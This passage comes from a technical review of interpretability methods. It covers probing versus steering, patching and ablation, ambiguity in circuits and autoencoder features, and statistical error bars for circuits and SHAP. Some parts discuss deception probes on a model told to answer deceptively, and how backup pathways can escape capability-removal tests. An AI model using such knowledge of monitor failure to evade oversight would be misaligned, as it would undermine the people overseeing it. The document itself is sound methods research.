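where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each group. A small $\lambda$ corrects for unrelated variation, as the best probe does in the example. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference in averages. To make the comparison fair, they chose steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

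In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was. Sadeghi and Becker calculated these directions from a formula, so the result may not apply exactly to probes trained in the usual way. Still, it is good evidence that steering along a probe's weights can underestimate how much a model's behaviour depends on a concept.

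A similar problem appears in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicting instructions given to Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along the direction that best separated the activations scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of success. Averaging separate probes for each type of conflict gave a direction that scored above 0.65 in six of eight cases. Someone who tried only the first direction might have concluded that the model doesn't use this information.

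A negative result is stronger when several different methods have failed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to make answers correct more often, including using a probe's weights and using a difference in averages. All seven changed the outputs, but none in the intended way. However, the evaluations were small, and a combination of directions might have worked.

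#### Evidence on use in current models

Some probes pick up both information that the model uses and information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively and studied a truth probe on the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

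Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

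The shared features were likely to have the largest effect because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. Comparing the probe's other features with random ones is more informative, and suggests that the model makes some use of the probe's other features too. The flips also provide little evidence about honesty. In one test of the shared features, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the model's answers became no more accurate.

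Decodability is also a poor guide to where a model uses information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe worked well throughout layers 0 to 15, but the effect of interventions along the same direction had by far its clearest peak at layer 5. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Changing the middle-layer activations for the objects affected the count, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, probes could decode the count from the objects' activations, but changing those activations had no effect on it.

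Other probes do find directions that affect behaviour. In *Don't Ask* (2026), researchers steered models along probe directions for various internal states, then asked another model to pick the response that had been steered towards a given state. It chose correctly in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and state, compared with 50% for guessing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2-7B from one end of a correctness probe's direction to the other changed its results by 9.1 percentage points on 617 questions, while steering along control directions had no significant effect.

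These successes show that the directions can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on them. Steering may push activations to values they would never otherwise take. Removing the information, as Elazar and colleagues did, tests more directly whether the model needs it. Someone who only wants a probe to flag deceptive text may not need either test, because the probe can work even if the model doesn't use what it detects.

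## Whether interventions single out one mechanism

Patching or ablating a component identifies the effect of that change, which is a different estimand from the mechanism that researchers often report.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define that effect precisely. Take an input $x$, a component $V$ whose normal value on that input is $v$, a replacement value $v'$, and a measure of behaviour $m$, such as the probability of the right answer. The *indirect effect* of the component is

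$$\mathrm{IE}=m(V=v\mid x)-m(do(V=v')\mid x).$$

Researchers usually average this effect over many inputs. The average depends on the inputs, the measure and the replacement value. Mueller and colleagues warn that different replacement values pick out different kinds of components.

### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how an effect can be consistent with more than one mechanism. The input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either of them is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$.

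Setting $A$ to 0 never changes the output, because $B$ still carries the input. Setting $A$ to 1 changes the output whenever $X$ is 0, which happens with probability $1-p$. $A$'s average effect therefore has size 0 or $1-p$, depending on the replacement value, and both figures are correct.

Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and comparing the output with the full network's. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all reproduce the output perfectly. Choosing the simplest circuit again gives a wrong answer, since $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are the smallest, and they are tied.

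We can do better by using each circuit to predict what the network does when we set the value of a single component. If a circuit leaves a component out, the prediction is that setting it has no effect.

| Intervention | Network's output | $\{A\}$ predicts | $\{B\}$ predicts | $\{A,B\}$ predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| $A$ set to 0 | $X$ | 0 (wrong) | $X$ | $X$ |
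| $A$ set to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ (wrong) | 1 |
| $B$ set to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 (wrong) | $X$ |
| $B$ set to 1 | 1 | $X$ (wrong) | 1 | 1 |

Only $\{A,B\}$ predicts every row correctly. The two ablations alone would have been enough to single it out, even though neither changes the output, because $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ each predict a change that doesn't happen.

### Counting the circuits in a trained network

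*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, looked for such ties in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then combine the answers.

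Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then worked out which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could be computing, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations. They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

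As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if one is the other plus a connection that does nothing. The networks are also tiny. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers, and most of those layers had only three neurons. Joining any of these circuits to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so extra size in the earlier layers doesn't remove the ambiguity. Nobody has made a comparable count for a language model, where an exhaustive search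 is infeasible.

### Components that take over after an ablation

In the two-pathway network, both copies are always active. A language model can also have backups that become active only when another component fails. McGrath and colleagues called this the "hydra effect". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) cite it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* as a cause of false negatives, because a researcher may ablate an important component and see little change.

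Suppose that component $A$ adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a later component $C$ adds 1 only when $A$ is inactive. Ablating $A$ leaves the score at 1, so the measured effect is 0. If the researcher also holds $C$ at its usual value of 0, the score falls to 0 and the measured effect is 1. The first result matters to a developer who wants to remove the behaviour, because it means that ablating $A$ won't be enough. The second measures what $A$ normally contributes.

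### Patching a direction that the model doesn't use

Patching can also produce an effect through a pathway that is normally inactive. Researchers often patch a single direction in a layer instead of the whole layer, because they expect models to represent concepts as directions. Let $h_s$ be the activations on the prompt they copy from and $h_t$ the activations on the prompt they change. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

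$$h_t+\big(v^\top h_s-v^\top h_t\big)\,v .$$

Suppose a layer has two activations, and later layers read only the second. Let $h_s=(1,0)$ and $h_t=(-1,0)$. The two prompts differ only in the first activation, so replacing the whole layer leaves the output unchanged. But patching along the diagonal, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, gives $(0,1)$, which changes the second activation and therefore the output. Makelov and colleagues say that such a patch activates a *dormant pathway*.

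Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2, an early language model, on a task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with the name of the other person. A direction in one layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They don't reject the method, since further experiments supported a direction they found elsewhere in the model.

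In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, object to calling this an illusion. They point out that patches in the suspect layers made GPT-2 give the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They therefore see the result as a failed search rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the change in the gap between the two names' scores.

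Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for an illusion, which counts a direction as illusory if patching along only the part of it that affects later layers has a much smaller effect than patching along the whole direction. In a toy network with hidden activations $(x,0,x)$ and output $2h_2+h_3$, the third activation clearly carries the signal, but they calculate that patching along only the part of its direction that affects the output keeps just 20% of the effect.

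That figure depends on not rescaling the readable part to length 1. Rescaling closes the gap, because the rescaled part keeps 100% of the effect. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale it, but they say this would make the gap even larger. Their criticism still holds, because the test can't pick out the correct direction in this toy network with or without rescaling. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, also keeps 100% with rescaling, and it keeps 40% without, which is more than the correct direction does.

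The two groups disagree partly about what it means for a network to have a pathway. We can describe the two-activation layer just as exactly by its two diagonals. The activation along each diagonal differs between the prompts and affects the output, but the two effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many layers would contain pairs of real mechanisms that cancel perfectly. They may well be right, but patching alone can't establish it.

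### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction, the search for parts of a network that correspond to the variables of a proposed algorithm, has a similar weakness. Researchers learn an invertible map, usually linear, from a layer's activations to new coordinates and assign some of the coordinates to a variable. They then swap those coordinates between two inputs and check whether the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which it does.

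Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect map always exists if it can be as complicated as we like. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
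- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

If no two inputs produce the same activations, a flexible enough map can distinguish every input and arrange the coordinates to imitate any algorithm the researcher chooses.

Such a map may exist without being learnable from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues describe the one in their proof as extreme overfitting. But in experiments they learned maps that worked on held-out examples. On indirect object identification, flexible maps scored 100% for Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

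They also followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters through training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. A high score with a complicated map is therefore poor evidence that a network implements an algorithm. The complexity needed for a high score is more informative, much as code length was more informative than accuracy for probes.

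Restricting the search to linear maps works as an identifying assumption, but some concepts may not be stored linearly. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues used no flexible maps and still matched two different algorithms perfectly to their XOR network.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used patching to locate facts in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, then changed them by editing the weights. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues later found that these edits can work even on weights where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. If patching located where a model stores a fact, we might expect that to be the best place to edit it.

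Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. The edits are *rank-1*, meaning they add a fixed vector to a layer's output in proportion to how far the layer's input points in a chosen direction. This is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

Someone who only wants to correct a fact may not care where the model stored it, as long as the correction holds up, but corrections often don't. Makelov and colleagues cite work in which edits failed to change other facts that follow from the edited one, and Joshi and colleagues cite edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. For editing, Mueller and colleagues recommend prioritizing performance on the final task, and testing for unintended side effects and on unfamiliar inputs.

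### What a steering vector steers

A steering vector may contain parts that have almost no effect on the model's output. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to a layer's activations. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$ changes the scores by about $\alpha Jv$. If $Jv_0=0$, then small multiples of $v$ and $v+v_0$ have about the same effect, and behaviour alone can't show which is "the" direction for a concept.

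Venkatesh and Kurapath make this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) and test it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, they computed a steering vector and added random vectors at right angles to it. This changed trait scores by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which they consider negligible.

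This doesn't mean that a perpendicular vector steers as well as the original, because $v+v_\perp$ still contains all of $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath would have had to steer with $v_\perp$ alone to test that. There is also good evidence that the later layers did not ignore the additions. When the authors added a perpendicular vector as long as the original, the scores for the next word moved 54% to 105% as far as the original steering had moved them. If $Jv_\perp$ were zero, the scores would hardly have moved.

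Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the scores further than the addition did. But the replacement also changes the activations by about $\sqrt2$ times as much. Even if the later layers responded equally to every direction, we would expect the addition to move the scores about $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ times as far. For Qwen, the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. For Llama, it was between 0.47 and 0.68, perhaps lower because the replacement also removes the effect of $v$ itself. Many different vectors probably produce similar trait scores, but these experiments don't show that the vectors are equivalent in any stronger sense.

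#### Steering towards a letter

Researchers can also mislabel a real effect on the output. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, computed steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what each letter stood for.

With the original letters, the vectors raised the target answer's log-probability relative to a competing answer by 4.63 more than random vectors did, on average across four models. After the letters changed meaning, the vectors still favoured the original letter, by 3.00 to 4.13, while their effect on the original meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Someone who had tested only the original format would therefore have reported what was largely a vector for a letter as a vector for a social judgement.

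Gao and colleagues found that a part of each vector accounting for 15% of its squared length produced 96% of the letter effect. The effect almost disappeared when they computed the vectors from activations recorded before the model had read the answer options.

The results varied by dataset. On Social Chemistry 101, which also contains moral judgements, the vectors favoured the meaning over the letter in all five reassignments. Gao and colleagues also tested published steering vectors on Llama-2 models and found that multiple-choice results didn't reliably predict effects on open-ended answers. A refusal vector strongly favoured the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but didn't increase refusals in open-ended ones. A sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in open-ended answers but not in multiple-choice ones.

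They recommend matching the test to the claim. Researchers should change how the answers are written to test whether a vector controls a judgement, and examine free text to test whether it controls what a model writes.

### More than one dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions, often called a dictionary, and several dictionaries can fit the same activations. Suppose every activation is the sum of one of three colour directions and one of three shape directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, reconstructs every activation perfectly. Each activation uses two features, each with strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.

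A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, also gives perfect reconstruction. Only one feature is active at a time, with strength $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Training an autoencoder with room for nine features would therefore favour "red square" over "red" and "square", even if the network processes colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in real autoencoders. Lin and Liu report that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model, and that features from the larger one could be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one. They conclude that autoencoders don't recover the model's own directions. The missing third is weak evidence for this, because a small autoencoder may lack room for those features. The breakdown into combinations is a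 stronger reason not to treat each feature as a basic unit.

Autoencoders also start training from random weights, so two of the same size may learn different dictionaries. Researchers can train several and report which features recur. A feature that recurs is less likely to be an accident of one run, but recurrence doesn't prove that the network uses it. In the example above, every autoencoder with nine features might find "red square".

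Heap and colleagues (2025) found interpretable-looking features even in transformers with random weights. Joshi and colleagues add that descriptions of such features can get high automated scores. The probing experiments showed that random layers preserve information about individual words, so a feature can respond to a particular word and be described accurately even if training didn't create that feature.

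### Narrowing the set of explanations

When several components can do the same job, the main remedy is to use more varied interventions. Joshi and colleagues recommend both restoring a component in a run where the behaviour has failed and removing it from a normal run. In the two-pathway network, restoring $A$ brings the output back but removing $A$ does not disrupt it, so $A$ is sufficient but not necessary.

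Finding the backup means removing components together, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. These heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The backup for a given head may also differ from prompt to prompt.

More assumptions or more informative data can help single out a dictionary of features. *Causal representation learning* studies when a method can recover underlying variables from observations that mix them. Without further assumptions this is impossible, because an invertible remixing of the recovered variables would fit the observations equally well.

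Joshi and colleagues describe one way around this, the *sparse shift autoencoder*, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the concepts change in varied enough combinations, the method provably recovers the ones that change, up to their order and scale. The method can't separate concepts that always change together, but a researcher can look for pairs in which only one of them changes. It is harder to check whether a language model's activations meet the theorem's other conditions.

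Some uses don't require identifying the individual variables. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs the variables only up to an invertible linear transformation, because a linear classifier can undo the transformation. Steering needs the right subspace for a concept but not the individual axes within it, whereas editing a piece of knowledge needs the individual variables. They leave open whether weaker requirements would work in practice.

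If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. A researcher who had tested only the overall output of the two-pathway network should report that either pathway is enough to produce that output and that both explanations fit the data. A list of 85 circuits would be less helpful, but the researcher could report which components they all share and for which interventions their predictions differ.

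### When an overseer needs a unique mechanism

Méloux and colleagues point out that physics also has rival descriptions of the same system. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different terms but make the same predictions, so an engineer can use either. Similarly, an overseer can use a steering vector that reduces harmful answers without knowing whether others would too, if someone has measured its effect on the relevant kinds of prompts.

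Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. The model may have detected toxicity, or it may have reacted to the mention of a particular demographic group, and these explanations call for different decisions. If every toxic prompt in the test set mentions such a group, both explanations fit. An overseer can distinguish between them by testing harmless prompts that mention a group and toxic prompts that don't.

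Removing a dangerous capability is harder, because the overseer needs to know about every pathway that could produce it. Suppose a developer disables the main pathway, and a backup works on only one prompt in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random prompts would miss the backup about 90% of the time. Finding the unique smallest circuit wouldn't help, since it would leave out the backup. The developer needs evidence about what the model can still do after that circuit is disabled.

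## What error bars on interpretability results measure

Repeating a study may give a different result even when only one explanation fits the evidence. An error bar describes how much the result would vary across repeats, so its meaning depends on what the researchers change each time.

| What changes | How to measure its effect | Example of what it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Draw new inputs or resample the old ones | A probe's accuracy on other passages from the same source |
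| Random seed | Rerun with new random numbers | The features that a sparse autoencoder learns |
| Method settings | Rerun with other reasonable choices | The circuit found with a different ablation value |
| Labels | Have other people label the inputs | Which passages count as deceptive |
| Trained model | Train the model again | Whether a lender's model relies on income or on the debt-to-income ratio |

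An interval that covers one source of variation doesn't measure the others. If ten seeds all give a probe an accuracy near 0.90 on the same 200 passages, the seed has little effect, but accuracy could still be 0.84 on another 200 passages. Results also depend on who analyzes the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a neuroscience study in which research groups got different results from the same data and the same question.

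Ghidini argues that researchers should deal with uncertainty about the model before they explain it. That suits a hospital that uses a single X-ray classifier and has no reason to care what a retrained one would do. But a claim about language models in general needs evidence from several models, each of which counts as one observation.

### Two hundred passages from twenty templates

The deception probe that was right on 180 of 200 passages had a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.94, assuming that the passages were independent. Suppose instead that the team wrote 20 templates and filled in each one ten times with different names and places. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two results from the same template, $m$ the number of passages per template and $n$ the total number of passages. The standard error is then

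$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}.$$

With $\rho=0.3$, the factor in square brackets is $1+9\times0.3=3.7$, so the 200 passages give about as much information as $200/3.7\approx54$ independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.021 to 0.041, and the interval widens to about 0.82–0.98. Correcting for the small number of templates would widen it slightly more, to about 0.81–0.99.

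Filling in each template 100 times would give 2,000 passages, but they would be only as informative as 65 independent ones. The effective number could not exceed $20/0.3\approx67$, however many passages the team generated from these templates. Writing 200 templates and using each once would give 200 independent passages.

### Resampling, and testing thousands of features

Many interpretability outputs have no simple formula for the standard error, but researchers can often use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and more than a third do not appear at all. They rerun the analysis on the new dataset, repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

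Researchers should resample whatever they would have to collect again for a new study. For the deception probe, that means resampling whole templates, because resampling single passages would give roughly the original, overly narrow interval. Researchers also have to decide how much of the analysis to rerun. If they keep the probe fixed and resample only the test passages, the interval describes this particular probe. If they also resample the training passages and retrain the probe each time, it describes probes trained in this way.

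A researcher who tests many features needs a further correction. The simplest, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0000004. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, but the researcher may miss many real differences. Getting p-values that small would take about 2.6 million shuffles of the labels. A faster approach is to record only the largest difference among all the features in each shuffle. A feature passes if its difference with the original labels exceeds 95% of those maxima, and 1,000 shuffles are usually enough.

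A researcher who wants a list of candidates for further study can tolerate some false positives. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits their expected share of the list. Suppose 1,000 of the 131,000 features have p-values below 0.001. Chance would produce about 131 of these, or 13% of the list. If 900 features have p-values below 0.0003, chance would account for about 39 of them, or 4%. The procedure picks the loosest threshold that keeps this share within a chosen limit, such as 5%. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, which may not hold for an autoencoder's features.

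Neither correction adjusts the estimated size of an effect. The feature with the largest difference out of 131,000 probably ranks first partly by chance, so its measured difference is likely to be too large. An ordinary interval around that difference doesn't account for the selection. Measuring the chosen feature again on new passages avoids the problem.

### How much circuits change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied the bootstrap to circuits. They first define what a circuit-finding method is trying to estimate. Take an *edge* $e$, a connection between two components, along with a prompt $x$ and an altered prompt $x'$, for example one with a different name. Let $S(e,x,x')$ be the change in the model's output on $x$ when the edge carries the value it would have on $x'$. The target parameter is the average over all the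 prompt pairs that represent the behaviour,

$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[S(e,x,x')\big].$$

Researchers estimate $\mu_e$ from a finite set of prompts, then use a selection rule to turn the scores into a circuit. Calculating every score exactly takes too long for most purposes, since even the smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 edges. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) approximates each score by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, much as Integrated Gradients does.

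In GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect, and when the effect was estimated with edge attribution patching (EAP), it often exceeded the mean. Variation between prompts largely averages out. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation equal to the mean gives a standard error of a tenth of the mean. The variation is therefore weaker evidence that the circuits are unreliable than Méloux and colleagues take it to be. The rule for selecting edges probably causes much of the unreliability, because many edges have similar scores and a small error can push one across the cut-off.

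They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled datasets for each of several tasks and models. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, two 20-edge circuits that share 10 edges have an index of $10/30\approx0.33$. The table shows the average index over all pairs of circuits.

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GPT-2 small |
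|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a later year | 0.42 | 0.33 | not reported |
| Indirect object identification | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The overall average was 0.56. The perfect score for GPT-2 comes from a circuit with only one edge, and without that circuit the average is 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, a standard that only the one-edge circuit would meet.

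Circuits changed much less when the researchers generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts than when they resampled the data. For the five combinations of task and model that had all three tests, overlap averaged 0.43 under resampling, 0.75 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes, even though individual edges fluctuate. But a new dataset of the same size should normally change a circuit about as much as resampling does. The datasets may therefore have differed in some other way, such as size, or the bootstrap may exaggerate the variation, as it can when a procedure involves a sharp cut-off.

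Many of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. Under resampling, the Llama circuits for indirect objects and for verbs gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts. When circuits fail this badly, disagreement among them is a problem with the method and isn't evidence that the model has several good explanations.

Changing the method's settings gave a clearer case of rival explanations. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 5 and 20 edges that had only one edge in common. Yet the circuits differed from the full model on almost the same share of prompts, 10% and 11%. The choice of edges was still far from arbitrary. When the researchers varied many settings at once on the task of naming a later year, only 464 of GPT-2's edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

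However, some settings change the estimand, and the resulting spread should not count as error. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues created the altered prompts by adding random noise to the word vectors, and the circuits changed with the amount of noise. Since $\mu_e$ is defined relative to the altered prompts, each amount of noise gives a different $\mu_e$, and the results may all be right. In contrast, EAP and EAP-IG estimate the same $\mu_e$, so at least one is wrong when they disagree.

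Méloux and colleagues point out that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since noise could also cause instability. Stability does not prove that an explanation is unique either. In the network where $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, a program that always tried $A$ first would return $\{A\}$ on every resample, so its Jaccard index would be 1 even though it missed $B$.

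### Testing and certifying a circuit

Earlier work had asked whether a given circuit was any good, without asking how much it would change. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into tests:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to beat each other on a random example.
- *Independence.* Once someone removes the circuit, the rest of the model's score is unrelated to the full model's score.
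- *Minimality.* Every edge matters more than most edges on random paths added to the circuit. The test applies a Bonferroni correction across edges.

Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, the one for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The other two, GPT-2's circuits for identifying indirect objects and for predicting later years, passed none. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and half of those in the later-years circuit could be removed with little effect. Even so, removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model.

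The null hypothesis in all three tests is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence that it falls short. With few enough examples, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

More recent methods try to build stability into the search. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run any circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the data and keep only the components that it selects almost every time. In their standard set-up for images, each subset leaves out every example with probability $p=0.6$, and a component must appear more than $\tau=95\%$ of the time. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that the decision to keep a component would survive up to

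$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. With these settings $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Some of their experiments reach 59, which requires leaving out about 99% of the examples each time and therefore a large dataset.

On ImageNet photographs, the best certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary ones, and were about half the size. But Anani and colleagues test the circuit for crocodiles only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% while the full model scored 7%, so they may be useful, but they hardly reproduce the model's behaviour. The guarantee also covers only small edits to the dataset. If nearly every crocodile in the photographs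 were next to water, a component that detects water could be stable under those edits.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead addresses variation in the inputs, with proofs that hold across a continuous range of them. Anani and colleagues note that methods based on exact verification so far work only for small models.

### Intervals for Shapley values

With 20 features, an exact Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over $2^{19}$, or about 524,000, subsets of the other features. Software usually averages over a random sample of subsets instead. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.5, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{100}=0.05$. The software may also sample the reference inputs that supply values for the features outside each subset. *The Explanation Game* (2019) derives a single interval that accounts for both kinds of sampling.

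People often care more about which feature ranks first than about its exact score. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top-ranked feature really has the highest score, taking into account that the researcher picked it because it came first. For a classifier trained on German credit data, the test failed to confirm the top feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of applicants.

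More computing can fix this. To separate two features whose scores differ by $\Delta$, Goldwasser and Hooker estimate that each needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\Delta}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

samples, where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of their contributions. If both are 0.5, a gap of 0.1 takes about 190 samples and a gap of 0.02 about 4,800. The applicant, the model and the definition of SHAP stay fixed throughout, so the result is a reliable ranking of SHAP scores and nothing more.

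Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct intervals for a feature's average absolute or squared SHAP score over a population. Simply averaging the absolute or squared estimates gives a biased result. For example, if a feature's true score is always 0 but the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average square is 0.01 rather than 0. Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms, one for errors in the estimated scores and one for errors in the model behind them. Because the absolute value has a kink at zero, they also replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

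These intervals are valid for large samples if the estimates of the scores, the model and the correction terms are accurate enough. The combinations of feature values that SHAP creates must also be possible in the population. In a simulation with five features, the corrections made the estimated scores more accurate, but the researchers did not check how often the intervals contained the true average.

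Their estimand also differs from the one most auditors want, because it describes the true relationship between the features and the outcome rather than a particular model's predictions. A bank could use it to learn whether income predicts default. To learn how much its model relies on income, the bank should compute SHAP scores for that model and treat the applicants as the sample.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) describes intervals for whole types of input, such as text or images, with a guarantee that does not require a large sample.

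### When more data does not help

A narrow interval can still be misleading. In the network with two identical pathways, setting $A$ to 0 has no effect on any input, so every bootstrap resample gives 0 and the interval has zero width. The interval is correct for the effect of that ablation, but taking it as evidence that $A$ plays no part would be a mistake, and testing more inputs would not reveal it.

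A *sensitivity analysis* can reveal some of these problems. The researcher reruns the analysis under other reasonable choices and reports how the answer changes. Here, also setting $A$ to 1 would reveal an effect. The range of answers covers only the choices the researcher thought to try, and it is not a 95% interval because those choices were not drawn at random.

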